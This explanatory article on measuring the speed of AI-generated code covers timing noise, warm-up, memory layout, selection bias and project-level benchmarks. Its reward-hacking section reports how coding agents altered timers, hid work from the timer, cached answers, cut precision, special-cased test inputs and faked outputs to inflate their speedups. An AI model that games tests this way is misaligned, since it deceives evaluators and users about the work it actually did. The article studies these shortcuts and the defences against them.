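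In one example, a contest problem, the task is to decide whether ax + by = c has a solution in non-negative whole numbers x and y, given whole numbers a, b and c. A brute-force program tries values of x and y up to 10,000. The largest permitted input is a = b = 100 and c = 10,000, but the program finishes it almost at once because x = 0 and y = 100 is a solution. With a = b = 2 and c = 9,999, there is no solution because the left side is always even, so the program tries more than 12 million pairs.

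Yang and colleagues tested WEDGE's inputs on 33,020 C++ programs for 154 contest problems. On average, the programs executed 84.5% more instructions with these inputs than with inputs from an adapted version of EvalPerf's method. Compared with the problems' original tests, WEDGE's inputs increased the work by a factor of 363 on average but only 1.65 at the median, so a minority of programs with severe weaknesses account for most of the average.

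Changing the test inputs can change whether generated code measures as faster or slower than the code it replaced. Yang and colleagues re-timed code from PIE, a set of models trained to speed up C++ programs. One version of PIE had an average speedup of 0.93 on the original tests, meaning its programs were slower on average than the ones they replaced. On WEDGE's inputs, its average speedup was 1.18.

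The higher figure is not necessarily the fairer one. WEDGE searches for inputs that slow down the original program, but the rewritten program may be slow on other inputs that this search does not target. A more balanced test would search for slow inputs to each program and run both programs on all of them. Even then, the result would measure performance on difficult inputs rather than typical ones.

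Rua and colleagues chose a small set of inputs to represent all the available tests for each of PerfArena's LeetCode problems. They measured each input's effects on the processor, including instruction count and cache misses, and grouped inputs with similar effects. They kept one input from each group, plus the input that used the most energy, for a typical total of five per problem. They then weighted each input by how many of the original tests it resembled. In a check on 20 problem-language combinations, the smaller set reversed which of two programs came out faster in 1.5% of comparisons.

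### Warming up

A program's first few runs are often slower than later ones. Its data may not yet be in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Programs in languages such as Java and JavaScript also usually run on a virtual machine, software that first interprets the code, then compiles the parts that run most often as the program runs.

The length of a test can determine which program is faster. Suppose program A always takes 10 ms per call, while program B takes 50 ms for each of its first 100 calls and 5 ms after that. A takes less total time for fewer than 900 calls, and B takes less for more than 900. A would therefore suit a short script, while B would suit a server that runs for weeks.

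Evaluators usually discard the early runs and assume that the rest show the program at its best. In *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold* (2016), Barrett, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues tested this assumption with six small, widely studied programs and seven virtual machines. They ran each program 2,000 times in a row and repeated this 30 times. Before each repetition, they restarted the computer and waited for it to return to the same temperature. They also turned off network connections and the processor's temporary speed boosts.

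Depending on the computer and operating system, only 30.0% to 43.5% of the combinations of virtual machine and program consistently reached a steady state of peak performance. Some became slower over time, and others never settled. The most common result was inconsistency, with the same program warming up normally after one start and badly after another. On the two Linux computers, nearly three quarters of individual starts went well, so an evaluator who timed only one start could easily miss the problem. These virtual machines are about ten years old, so the percentages may be different today.

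PerfArena's harness calls each LeetCode program repeatedly for 1.5 seconds and discards the first 30% of that time. When Rua and colleagues tripled both periods for a sample of programs, the time per call changed by a median of 0.8%, but in C# it fell by 3.1%. PerfArena compares C# programs only with each other, so most of that error should cancel out unless one program warms up more slowly than another. In SWE-Opt, Sarıkayak and colleagues instead continue the warm-up until recent running times have stopped varying much or it reaches a set limit.

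### Where the program sits in memory

A program's speed can depend on where its code and data are in memory. *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) showed this by changing the size of the environment, a block of text settings that the operating system gives to every program. Adding text to the environment often changed a small test program's running time by about 33%, and once by almost 300%, even though the program did not use the settings.

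The operating system puts the environment in memory before the stack, where the program keeps its local variables. A longer environment moves those variables to different addresses, and the order in which a linker joins the compiled files similarly changes the addresses of the program's code. Both can change how fast the program runs, because some addresses suit the processor's hardware better than others.

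Mytkowicz and colleagues then asked whether GCC's -O3 setting produces faster code than -O2, which applies fewer optimisations. They compiled 12 standard test programs both ways and varied only the environment size or the link order. The table shows some of the largest effects.

| Program | What they varied | Lowest speedup of -O3 over -O2 | Highest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| perlbench | Link order | 0.92 | 1.10 |
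| perlbench | Environment size | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| lbm | Environment size | 0.88 | 1.09 |

An evaluator could report that -O3 makes lbm 12% slower or 9% faster, depending on the environment size. More runs with the same settings would not reveal the error, because each result was highly repeatable. Most programs varied much less. On the newer of the two processors, the median gap between the highest and lowest speedup was 0.02 for link order and 0.01 for environment size. On the older one, the median gaps were 0.08 and 0.04. Both processors are now very old, so these figures are only a rough guide to current hardware.

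One remedy is to vary the layout and average the results. Mytkowicz and colleagues combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes. Across these 484 arrangements, the average speedup of -O3 on perlbench was 1.007, with a margin of error of 0.003. The improvement was real but less than a tenth of that measured in the best single arrangement.

Curtsinger and Berger automated this idea in a tool called Stabilizer, which repeatedly moves a program's code and data to random positions while the program runs. Its median slowdown is less than 7%. Using another compiler, LLVM, on the same family of test programs, they found that -O2 was clearly better than -O1, but they could not distinguish the effect of -O3 over -O2 from random noise. Microsoft's *Stabilizer*, a summary of a talk about the tool, describes a compiled program as one sample from its possible layouts, however many times an evaluator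 runs it.

This matters most when the claimed improvement is small. If one generated C++ program beats another by 3%, the difference may come from the layout and disappear when someone adds an unrelated function. Shifts like those in the table are much too small to explain SuperCoder's average speedup of 1.46 over GCC's -O3 code.

### How many runs it takes

Repeated runs of an unchanged program also take different times. Other software competes for the processor, and a hot processor may slow down. If an evaluator runs all of program A's tests before program B's, the heat from A's runs can slow B down. Alternating the programs or running them in random order spreads these effects across both programs.

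Timings from shared computers can be very noisy. Rua and colleagues submitted each program to LeetCode's online judge five times. A program's longest reported time was typically 1.26 times its shortest, and 8.5 times in the worst case. This variation between runs of the same program is as large as many of the differences between models. Earlier studies relied on the judge. For example, Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024), in *GitHub Copilot*, used its rankings to conclude that Copilot's code was more efficient than the average human's, although they warned that the measurements might not be fully trustworthy.

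PerfArena takes the measurements for its final rankings one at a time on a dedicated computer. The standard deviation of a LeetCode program's running times was typically 1.3% of their mean. With seven runs, this gives a 95% margin of error of 1.2% for each program's mean time. The margin for the difference between two means is √(1.2² + 1.2²), or 1.7%, so Rua and colleagues treated any smaller difference as a tie. The longer programs varied by 2.8%, which gave a tie margin of 3.7%. Neither margin covers the effect of code layout, because the harness compiles each program only once.

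Suppose program A takes 98 ms on average and program B takes 100 ms, and each has a standard deviation of 3 ms. If the evaluator runs each program n times, the standard error of the difference between their means is

3 × √(2/n) ms.

The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the evaluator knows their size. The last column shows the chance that the measured difference is large enough to pass the usual 95% test.

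| Runs of each program | Standard error | Chance that B looks faster | Chance of a clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 ms | 32% | 8% |
| 7 | 1.6 ms | 11% | 24% |
| 18 | 1.0 ms | 2% | 52% |
| 36 | 0.7 ms | 0.2% | 81% |
| 72 | 0.5 ms | under 0.01% | 98% |

With one run each, the slower program appears faster almost a third of the time. It takes about 18 runs of each program for a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and about 36 for an 80% chance. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the difference, so an 80% chance of detecting a 1% gap would take about 144 runs of each program, and a 0.2% gap about 3,600. At that point, memory layout could easily change the timings by more than the gap itself.

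Sarıkayak and colleagues use a harness that keeps measuring until the margin of error is narrow enough, then repeats the process in several newly started containers, since results can also differ between containers. They count an improvement only if it is at least twice as large as the noise.

### Summarising the times

The choice of average can change which program appears faster, even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose program A takes 10 ms in four runs and 50 ms in a fifth, while program B takes 12 ms every time. A has the lower median, 10 ms against 12, but B has the lower mean, 12 ms against 18. If the slow run came from another program using the processor, the median is the better summary. If A itself sometimes pauses to free memory, the delay is part of its running time and will affect a user who runs it many times.

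Average speedups across tasks can also mislead. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model whose programs are half as fast as a rival's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one. Its average speedup is (99 × 0.5 + 100)/100, or about 1.5, although its programs are slower on nearly every task. The geometric mean is 0.53, which better reflects the usual result. But if that one task takes up most of a company's computing time, the company should still choose this model.

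### Picking the fastest of many candidates

When an evaluator times many samples and keeps the fastest, the winner's measured time is usually too low, because the selection favours programs that had lucky runs.

Suppose 100 programs all take 100 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 3 ms, and the evaluator runs each once. The lowest time will be about 92.5 ms on average, so the evaluator would report a speedup of 1.08 over a typical program, although all the programs are equally fast. With 10 programs the lowest time would be about 95.4 ms, and with 1,000 about 90.3 ms, so the error grows as the search gets larger.

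Noise also hides programs that really are faster. If one of the 100 programs takes 98 ms and the rest take 100 ms, the faster one has only about a 4% chance of recording the lowest time in a single round.

The simplest correction is to time the winner again, as Hajizadeh and Jana did, and report only the new measurements. These are free of the selection error, though they can't show that the winner was the fastest candidate. A search system such as AlphaEvolve selects winners repeatedly, so without repeated timing it could fill its pool with programs that only measured fast by chance.

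A best-of-several score is hard to interpret without this step, as Siroš and colleagues' results show. Copilot's correct C++ programs ranked at the 63rd percentile for speed on average. When the researchers counted only the highest-ranked suggestion for each problem, the average rose to the 86th. Some suggestions were no doubt faster than others, but part of the increase probably came from noise in the judge's timings.

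Timing noise causes little selection error in PerfArena's reference programs. If all 13 programs for a problem were equally fast, noise of 1.3% over seven runs would make the reference look less than 1% faster than it was, which is negligible compared with GPT-6 Astra's average ratio of 1.73.

### Changing the machine

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a kernel's speedup over PyTorch changes from one GPU to another. It used kernels from five AI systems, written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. On each of six Nvidia GPUs, the harness timed each correct kernel 100 times after 25 warm-up runs and took the median. The researchers then calculated the speedup separately for each GPU.

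Dividing each kernel's highest speedup on any of the GPUs by its lowest gives a median ratio of 2.15, a mean of 2.73 and a maximum of 21.4. A kernel with a speedup of 1.5 on one GPU and 0.7 on another has a ratio of about 2.1, so typical variation between GPUs can turn an improvement into a slowdown. The share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on the A100 to 76% on the L20.

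Some of this variation comes from PyTorch, which may be better tuned for some GPUs than others. The ratio also compares the best and worst of six, and two machines chosen at random would usually differ less. But the median speedup across all the kernels and GPUs was almost exactly 1, so even modest variation can change whether a kernel counts as faster than PyTorch.

The balance between arithmetic and memory speed is one reason for such reversals. Suppose kernel P moves 4 GB of data and does a trillion operations, while kernel Q moves 2 GB but does two trillion operations because it recalculates some values instead of storing them. Each kernel's minimum running time is the longer of its data-moving time and its arithmetic time, as with the hardware limit in SOL-ExecBench.

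| GPU (invented figures) | Kernel P | Kernel Q | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 TB and 500 trillion operations per second | 2 ms | 4 ms | P |
| 1 TB and 1,000 trillion operations per second | 4 ms | 2 ms | Q |

Neither kernel is best on both GPUs. An evaluator who wants a result for several machines has to test on all of them, or state how much each one matters.

### Counting instructions instead of seconds

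Counting the machine instructions a program executes avoids most timing noise. Modern processors have built-in counters for this, and reading them adds little work. Liu and colleagues found that repeated counts differed by at most a few hundred instructions, even though many of their programs executed billions. They ran EvalPerf on four computers, and each model's score hardly changed. GPT-4 Turbo's, for example, stayed between 89.9% and 90.7%.

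Instruction counts are a weak measure of running time because instructions take different amounts of time. Reading a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as reading it from the cache. A program that adds up a large table row by row usually reads neighbouring numbers, which are already in the cache. If it goes column by column, it may execute almost the same number of instructions but take several times as long.

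Instruction counts and running times can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a program has improved. On the original tests in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the PIE model with an average speedup of 0.93 in running time, which is a slowdown, had an average speedup of 1.32 in instructions. Noise in the short runs may explain part of this discrepancy, but it would not have been visible from instruction counts alone.

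A simulator is a program that imitates a processor. It can model the effects of caches and still give the same result every time, and an evaluator can use it to study a processor they do not own. But simulating a program is much slower than running it directly, simulation is hard to set up for languages such as Python, and the simulated timings may not match those of a real processor.

Repeatable results can also be biased. When Mytkowicz and colleagues repeated their experiment in a simulator, the speedup from -O3 on the program bzip2 ranged from 0.8 to 1.1 depending on the link order. The simulator produces the same result every time for a given layout, but a different layout can turn a measured speedup into a slowdown.

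Instruction counts are most useful for removing programs that do far more work than the others, such as a prime test that tries every divisor up to n − 2. The evaluator can then time the remaining programs on the machine where they will run. This screening can reject the fastest program if some candidates use several processor cores. In the earlier example of checking a list for duplicates, parallel sorting was fastest but would execute more instructions in total than ordinary sorting.

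## Programs that score as fast without being faster

A flaw in the test can make a program look hundreds of times faster than it is, whereas timing noise usually makes it look only a few per cent faster. Timing the program again doesn't correct for the flaw, because it has the same effect on every run.

A program can get a low measured time by doing its job quickly, or by exploiting a weakness in how the test harness checks answers or records time. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score through such a weakness instead of doing the task better. A search that selects only for the lowest measured time finds programs that exploit these weaknesses as well as programs that are faster.

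### Why the best score is the most suspect

Testing more candidate programs makes it more likely that the winner exploits a flaw in the speed test, even if the share of such programs stays the same. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw and always scores better than the legitimate programs. The chance that such a program wins is 1% with ten candidates, 63% with a thousand, and nearly 100% with ten thousand.

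Genuine speedups also have limits, because a program must at least read its input and write its output, but a program that skips the work can finish in almost no time. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 candidates, 20 of which exploit a flaw.

| Measured speedup | Honest programs | False programs | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Above 2 | 76 | 19 | 20% |
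| Above 10 | 2 | 14 | 88% |
| Above 100 | 0 | 6 | 100% |

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how much the winner's score overstates its quality, on average, when the errors follow a bell curve:

√(V(1 − λ)) × m_N.

V is the variance of the errors, λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, and m_N is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. V includes every kind of error, not just the noise between runs, so timing the winner again removes only part of the overstatement.

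Under this formula, as with timing noise, the overstatement grows only slowly as candidates are added. Shortcuts behave differently because most candidates have no such error and a few have an enormous one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses how selecting for a high score weakens the link between the score and the real goal. With bell-curve errors, the correlation between score and goal falls towards zero very slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme errors are much more common, as in a power-law distribution, the correlation can become negative, which would mean that among the top-scoring programs, those with higher scores tend to be worse.

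### The shortcuts that agents took

SOL-ExecBench, the benchmark that compares kernels with a hardware limit, has the most detailed count of reward hacking. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of their agents' submissions, or 14.5%, for this reason. The table shows the four most common kinds.

| Kind of shortcut | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the arithmetic in lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
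| Altering the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Storing answers during the correctness check and reusing them | 67 | 1.6% |

A few others did the work for the correctness check and skipped it afterwards. The overall rate comes from agents that spent several rounds competing for speed, so it is weak evidence of how often a model takes shortcuts when a programmer asks for one fast function. It also depends on automatic checks, including a language model that read the code, which can miss shortcuts or flag legitimate code. Zhang and colleagues had two models review 453 kernels that had beaten PyTorch in their stricter tests. Both models flagged the same six, but when the researchers read those six, they found that two were legitimate.

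Lowering numerical precision is the most common shortcut, and it is sometimes legitimate. Lin and colleagues allow it when the input and output data types match and the answers stay within tight tolerances. PyTorch's TF32 setting also gives up some precision for speed. An agent that does this without permission breaks the rules of the task, but a user who doesn't need the extra digits might welcome the faster code.

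Other shortcuts rely on a peculiarity of the test inputs. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. KernelBench's standard test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged, for a reported 374x speedup. The kernel did this only when the input was the size used in the test, and computed ReLU otherwise, so a test with other sizes would have missed the shortcut. The researchers caught it by keeping the size and changing the values, for example by multiplying them all by −1.

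### The kernel that was 283 times as fast

A loose definition of "correct" can also reward a kernel for doing almost nothing. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested generated kernels on 60 KernelBench problems. One was softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row had 393,216 entries, so the average correct output was about 0.0000025. The benchmark accepted errors of up to about 0.01 at the precision they used, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed.

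One kernel scored a speedup of 283 but wrote only 0.3% of its output. The researchers investigated it because a speedup that large was physically impossible. A correct kernel for this problem has to read and write about 6.4 GB, which takes at least 4 milliseconds at the 1.5 TB a second they say their GPU can achieve. A genuine speedup of 283 would therefore require a baseline of more than a second.

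The same problem produced a much less conspicuous error. Another kernel divided each row into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each piece separately, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. Its outputs were hundreds of times too large on average, but still small enough to pass. The kernel's speedup of 1.741 was plausible, so an alarm that responds only to extraordinary scores would have missed it. The researchers believed for two days that it was their best result.

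Both kernels came from ordinary sampling of models that had not been trained to maximise the score, and both scored well on the benchmark. An output of all zeros would have passed on four of the 60 problems.

Agarwal and colleagues propose three further checks. One measures error relative to the size of the correct answer, and another tests known properties, such as whether softmax rows add up to 1. The third compares how much of the output a kernel wrote with how much of the reference output is nonzero. They write that any one of these checks would have caught both kernels. However, the third would probably have missed the one with a speedup of 1.741, because that kernel filled every row with wrong numbers.

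The comparison with the reference matters because a valid kernel may leave much of its output unwritten. One such kernel in the study multiplied two triangular matrices and wrote only 50.01% of the result. It skipped the remaining entries because they are always zero, whereas PyTorch did the full multiplication and then set those entries to zero.

### Five programs that PerfArena left out

A program's speed ranking can also be doubtful even if the program gives the right answer on every input. In PerfArena, Rua and colleagues manually reviewed any correct program that ran at least twice as fast as the median of the others for the same problem and language. Among the longer programs, they found five shortcuts, which they excluded from the speed rankings but still counted as correct.

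Four of the five were solutions to a task about binary trees. The program has to build many trees in which every node above the bottom level has two children, walk through each tree and report the number of nodes. A tree with d levels below the top has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, or 2,097,151 if d is 20. Three programs by DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and one by GPT-5.5 calculated the answers from a formula and never built a tree. They ran 22 to 262 times as fast as the fastest program that built the trees.

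The formula is an excellent optimisation for someone who needs only the node counts, because it saves the time and memory of building the trees. But the task comes from the Benchmarks Game, a website that compares programming languages, and is meant to exercise memory allocation. The site's *binary-trees description* requires programs to use the same algorithm as well as give the correct result, and it states twice, "Don't optimize away the work." The formula breaks that rule, but a test that compares only outputs cannot detect this because the outputs are identical.

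The remaining program was Claude Opus 5.5's simulation of orbiting bodies, the Python program that compiled C code and ran 64 times as fast as the next fastest. The original rules are less help here, because the Benchmarks Game's *n-body description* requires a particular method of calculating the orbits but has no rule about calling C from Python. The Benchmarks Game also lists orbit programs that call code in another language directly, and advises readers to "always look at the source code".

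Rua and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the program, since PerfArena compares how well models write code in each language. But banning all compiled C would go too far, because it would rule out Python's built-in sort. A rule could allow code that comes with the language and forbid code that the program compiles for itself, but that choice depends on what the comparison is for.

PerfArena's harness calls each LeetCode program repeatedly with the same input, so a program that stores its answers can look them up instead of calculating them again. Rua and colleagues found 31 programs that did this, on three problems. Their review rule had caught only 13, because on one problem most of the Java and C# programs stored answers, which made the median fast too. When the researchers reran 30 of the programs in a way that cleared most stored answers between calls, the programs slowed down by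 a median factor of 30. The slowdown barely changed the ranking of the models. Storing answers is useful only when a program receives the same request more than once, as some servers do.

### Specialisation and exploitation

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *PERFOPT-Bench* when they asked coding agents to speed up 12 deliberately slow C projects. In the first round, a few agents reported speedups far larger than ordinary optimisation could easily explain.

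To decide which speedups to accept, the researchers first used an automatic screen to pick out suspicious cases. They then checked the results of hidden correctness tests, the measurement logs, the agent's code and the record of how the agent had worked. A performance expert judged the borderline cases. Passing the hidden tests was necessary but not sufficient, because a program can give correct outputs and still depend on a peculiarity of the benchmark.

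The audit found seven shortcuts. In four, the program constructed the expected answers without doing the intended work. Two others bypassed behaviour that the task required, and one substituted a file produced during the build, for an apparent 110-fold speedup. The researchers discarded all seven results and tested the agents again under stricter instructions. Six retests gave valid results, with speedups ranging from 1.0 to 13.1 times, so only some agents had more than a negligible real improvement available.

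In one case, an agent studied how the benchmark ran the program and rewrote the code to suit it. Cui and colleagues compare this to profile-guided optimisation, a respectable technique in which programmers measure typical use and tune the code for it. Tuning for one workload is good engineering if a company always runs that workload, but it exploits the test if the benchmark is supposed to measure performance on a whole family of workloads. The researchers concluded that the boundary has to be settled case by case.

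One suggested test is to replace the benchmark's data with equivalent data and see whether the program stays fast. The test is sensible, but someone still has to decide which data count as equivalent. Negative numbers are a fair substitute for positive ones if the task is a general ReLU, but not if the user's data can never be negative.

*SpecBench* (2026) applies a similar idea automatically. It normally counts a program as reward hacking if it is faster on the public test but fails the private test or runs no faster on it. Under this rule, a speedup of 3x on the public test and 1.01x on the private one would count as genuine, so SpecBench also reports the gap between the two speedups.

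Cui and colleagues' audit also has limits. Only one expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and the researchers did not examine every submission, so they could have missed a shortcut with an ordinary-looking speedup.

### What the defences cost

Most defences restrict what a program may do or what information it may use, and each restriction can also rule out a legitimate way to save time.

| Defence | Shortcut it prevents | Valid optimisation it can prevent |
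|---|---|---|
| Fresh data and objects for every run | Reusing stored answers | Storing answers to frequent requests |
| A single queue of work on the GPU | Hiding work from the timer | Running independent steps at the same time |
| Tighter limits on error | Reducing precision | Using precision that is low but sufficient |
| Keeping test inputs and sizes out of the prompt | Writing code around the test | Tuning code for a known input size |
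| Requiring a particular algorithm | Skipping the intended work | Using a better algorithm |

Lin and colleagues forbid the use of several GPU queues and accept that some kernels may then be unable to match a baseline made with PyTorch's compiler (the loss in the second row). They expect the heaviest kernels to lose little.

Zhang and colleagues normally let kernels specialise for a fixed input size, which they consider ordinary GPU programming. But to remove the last four shortcuts they had found, they took both the inputs and the sizes out of the prompt. This eliminated the shortcuts, but it also removed the information a model needs to specialise legitimately.

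Rules about method can also exclude real speedups. The Benchmarks Game refuses custom memory pools, which reserve a large block of memory and are a standard way to speed up programs that create many small objects. Cui and colleagues' stricter instructions require the program and its test driver to be compiled separately, which protects the driver but rules out merging the files so that the compiler can optimise them together.

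Some protections restrict the program less. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework and keeps the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes, where the kernel cannot alter them. This makes the test more complicated. Hidden inputs also leave programmers free to choose their methods, but they stop being useful if the evaluator repeatedly shows an agent which hidden tests it failed. Zhang and colleagues warn that the agent could then adjust its program to pass those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

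Checks can also be faulty. Agarwal and colleagues found ten errors in their measurements, two of which had hidden real improvements. In one, the reference and the generated kernels received different random weights, so three correct kernels appeared to be wrong by 140%. They found four of the ten errors by running a known-good kernel through the whole procedure.

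## Optimising whole projects

A new function or kernel can pass every check for shortcuts and run much faster than the one it replaces, yet make no noticeable difference to the software that contains it, because most of the code in a large project accounts for very little of the running time. Speeding up the project means first finding the bottleneck, the part that takes most of the time, and then changing it without breaking or slowing down the code that depends on it. The SWE-Opt tasks, collected by Sarıkayak and colleagues, come from projects with a median of 197,000 lines of Python, and the expert's improvement typically changed 40 of those lines.

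### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the most that a program can gain when one part of it gets faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967, about machines with several processors. Suppose a program takes time T, and one part accounts for a share s of that time. If the part becomes σ times as fast and nothing else changes, the new running time is

(1 − s)T + sT/σ,

so the speedup of the whole program is

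1 / ((1 − s) + s/σ).

As σ grows, s/σ shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − s) but never exceeds it.

Suppose a shop's search page takes 100 ms to produce. The database query takes 60 ms, building the page takes 30 ms and sorting the results takes 10 ms.

| Change | New time | Speedup of the page |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting ten times as fast | 91 ms | 1.10 |
| Sorting takes no time at all | 90 ms | 1.11 |
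| Database query 1.5 times as fast | 80 ms | 1.25 |
| Database query three times as fast | 60 ms | 1.67 |

Even a provably optimal sort would help less than a modest improvement to the query. But each part's share of the running time changes as other parts get faster. Once the query is three times as fast, sorting takes 10 of the remaining 60 ms, or 17% instead of 10%, and may be worth some effort.

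The law assumes that speeding up one part does not affect the others, but in real projects changes often interact. Suppose a program spends 100 ms on repeated calls to one function. Storing earlier results would avoid 90% of the calls, and a better algorithm would make each call ten times as fast. Either change alone would save 90 ms, but together they would save 99 ms rather than 180 ms.

Slowing down one part of a program can speed up the whole, so optimising each part separately doesn't always produce the fastest project. Suppose one part collects unsorted records in 10 ms and the next takes 40 ms to process them. If the first part spent 20 ms and delivered the records sorted, the second might need only 5 ms. The total would fall from 50 to 25 ms, although a benchmark of the first part alone would show a slowdown.

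### How much of the work generated kernels can affect

Kernel benchmarks measure how much faster a kernel is, but usually not its share of a real program's running time. In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues measured that share for seven workloads from three kinds of AI model. They timed each GPU kernel and grouped the kernels by name. One group contained matrix multiplication, attention and convolution, which already have heavily tuned libraries. Another contained simpler operations that a generated kernel might speed up, such as softmax and looking up entries in a table. The last column below applies Amdahl's law to that second group, assuming its kernels took no time.

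| Workload | Share that new kernels could affect | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, in use | 8.9% | 1.10 |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in training | 16.1% | 1.19 |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in use | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| Recommendation model, in training | 41.9% | 1.72 |
| Image model, in use | 46.1% | 1.86 |
| Image model, in training | 55.3% | 2.24 |
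| Recommendation model, in use | 58.2% | 2.39 |

Real kernels would gain much less. On KernelBench, GPT-5.6 beat PyTorch on 22 of 56 problems, with a median speedup of 1.235 on those 22. If it did equally well on the kernels in the language models, it would save between 0.7% and 1.3% of their running time. The researchers estimate about 1%. A table in their paper gives 1.3% to 2.5%, but those numbers appear to be based on GPT-5.6's better results on kernels for recommendation models.

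For recommendation models, the researchers wrote 12 new problems. GPT-5.6 beat the existing code on five of them, with a median speedup of 1.552. The projected saving for the recommendation model in use is therefore 58.2% × 41.7% × (1 − 1/1.552), or 8.6%. The largest gain came from a single kernel that looked up entries in eight tables and wrote out the combined result, replacing eight separate lookups and a step that joined them. Nobody put these kernels into a complete model and timed it, so all the savings are projections. They also come from one type of GPU and one input size per workload.

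The label "already optimal" is too strong for the tuned library kernels, since nobody has proved that they are. AlphaEvolve found a 23% speedup for a matrix multiplication kernel that Google had already tuned. The speedup cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%, which is still worthwhile at Google's scale. This illustrates Amdahl's law, which implies that the kernel accounted for about 5% of the training time.

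### Benchmarks built from experts' changes

Several benchmarks test agents on whole projects by drawing on speed improvements that expert programmers have already made to open-source software. The evaluator gives an agent the project as it was just before the expert's change and asks for a patch (a set of edits) that makes it faster. The evaluator then compares the result with the expert's version.

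*GSO* (Shetty, Jain et al., 2025) collects 102 such tasks from ten codebases. The agent receives a script that uses the slow part of the project, and an instruction not to optimise only for that script's inputs (Epoch AI's *GSO* reproduces the prompt). The evaluator then times the patch on hidden tests with other inputs. The main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) gives the experts' median speedup on GSO as 2.43×, so on a typical task the agent has to reach about 2.31×.

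The table compares GSO with three similar benchmarks. The results for SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency come from the summary in *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the evaluator times | First results for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Perf (2025) | 140 | The project's existing unit tests | Far behind the experts |
| GSO (2025) | 102 | Several hidden performance tests | Under 5% of tasks at 95% of the expert's speedup |
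| SWE-fficiency (2025) | 498 | One fixed workload | Under 0.23 of the expert's speedup |
| SWE-Opt (2026) | 102 | A range of input sizes and settings | A measurable change in running time on 15% to 18% of tasks |

SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's to score each task, then takes the harmonic mean of the scores, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score. An incorrect patch counts as no speedup. Suppose an agent matches the expert on nine tasks and breaks the code on a tenth, where the expert achieved a speedup of 100. Its scores are nine 1s and a 0.01, so the harmonic mean is 10/(9 + 100), or about 0.09, while the ordinary average is 0.90. One failure on a task with a huge expert speedup can therefore outweigh success on all the others, so the overall score of 0.23 does not mean that a typical patch achieved 23% of the expert's speedup.

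In SWE-Opt, Sarıkayak and colleagues ran three agents, based on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash. Their patches passed the correctness tests on 84% to 94% of tasks, but changed the running time by more than measurement noise on only 14.7% to 17.6%, compared with 93.1% for the experts. Some of the agents' changes may have been slowdowns, because the noise test counts changes in either direction. Only the agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 measurably changed peak memory, on 2% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the experts.

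Finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. In a separate test, the researchers gave six models the files that the expert had edited and asked for a patch in a single reply. The models measurably changed the running time on only 2% to 13% of tasks, though being unable to run the code probably held them back.

Scores on GSO have risen quickly since 2025. That winter, GSO (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* lists later scores of 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.2% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to the gap today.

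Small differences between GSO scores mean little. The Stanford list gives GPT-5.1 a score of 15.1%, while Deng and colleagues measured 20.6% for patches by the same model. Some of the successes may be shortcuts, such as storing answers between timed runs. The GSO leaderboard therefore includes a second score that excludes successes where its software detects a shortcut.

### Projects with known bottlenecks

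For PERFOPT-Bench, from July 2026, Cui and colleagues built 12 C projects, with a median of about 15,000 lines, and deliberately added performance bottlenecks. They tested seven combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it. After they removed the shortcuts, the geometric mean speedups ranged from 3.1 to 9.9 times. These are much larger than the experts' typical gains on GSO, as one would expect when the designers add large bottlenecks themselves.

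No combination was fastest on more than four of the 12 tasks. GLM-5.1 had the highest average speedup, 9.9, but was not the fastest on any task. It had no valid result on the two tasks where the other agents gained least. On the nine tasks that both GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 completed with the same agent software, OpenCode, GLM-5.1 averaged 9.8 and GPT-5.5 averaged 13.7.

Some results varied widely with the agent software. On a text-processing task, Claude Opus 4.7 achieved a speedup of 23.5 in OpenCode and 1.04 in Claude Code. Cui and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so luck may account for much of this difference. Each score reflects both the model and its software, and a single run is weak evidence of what the model could have done.

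### Why agents fall short of experts

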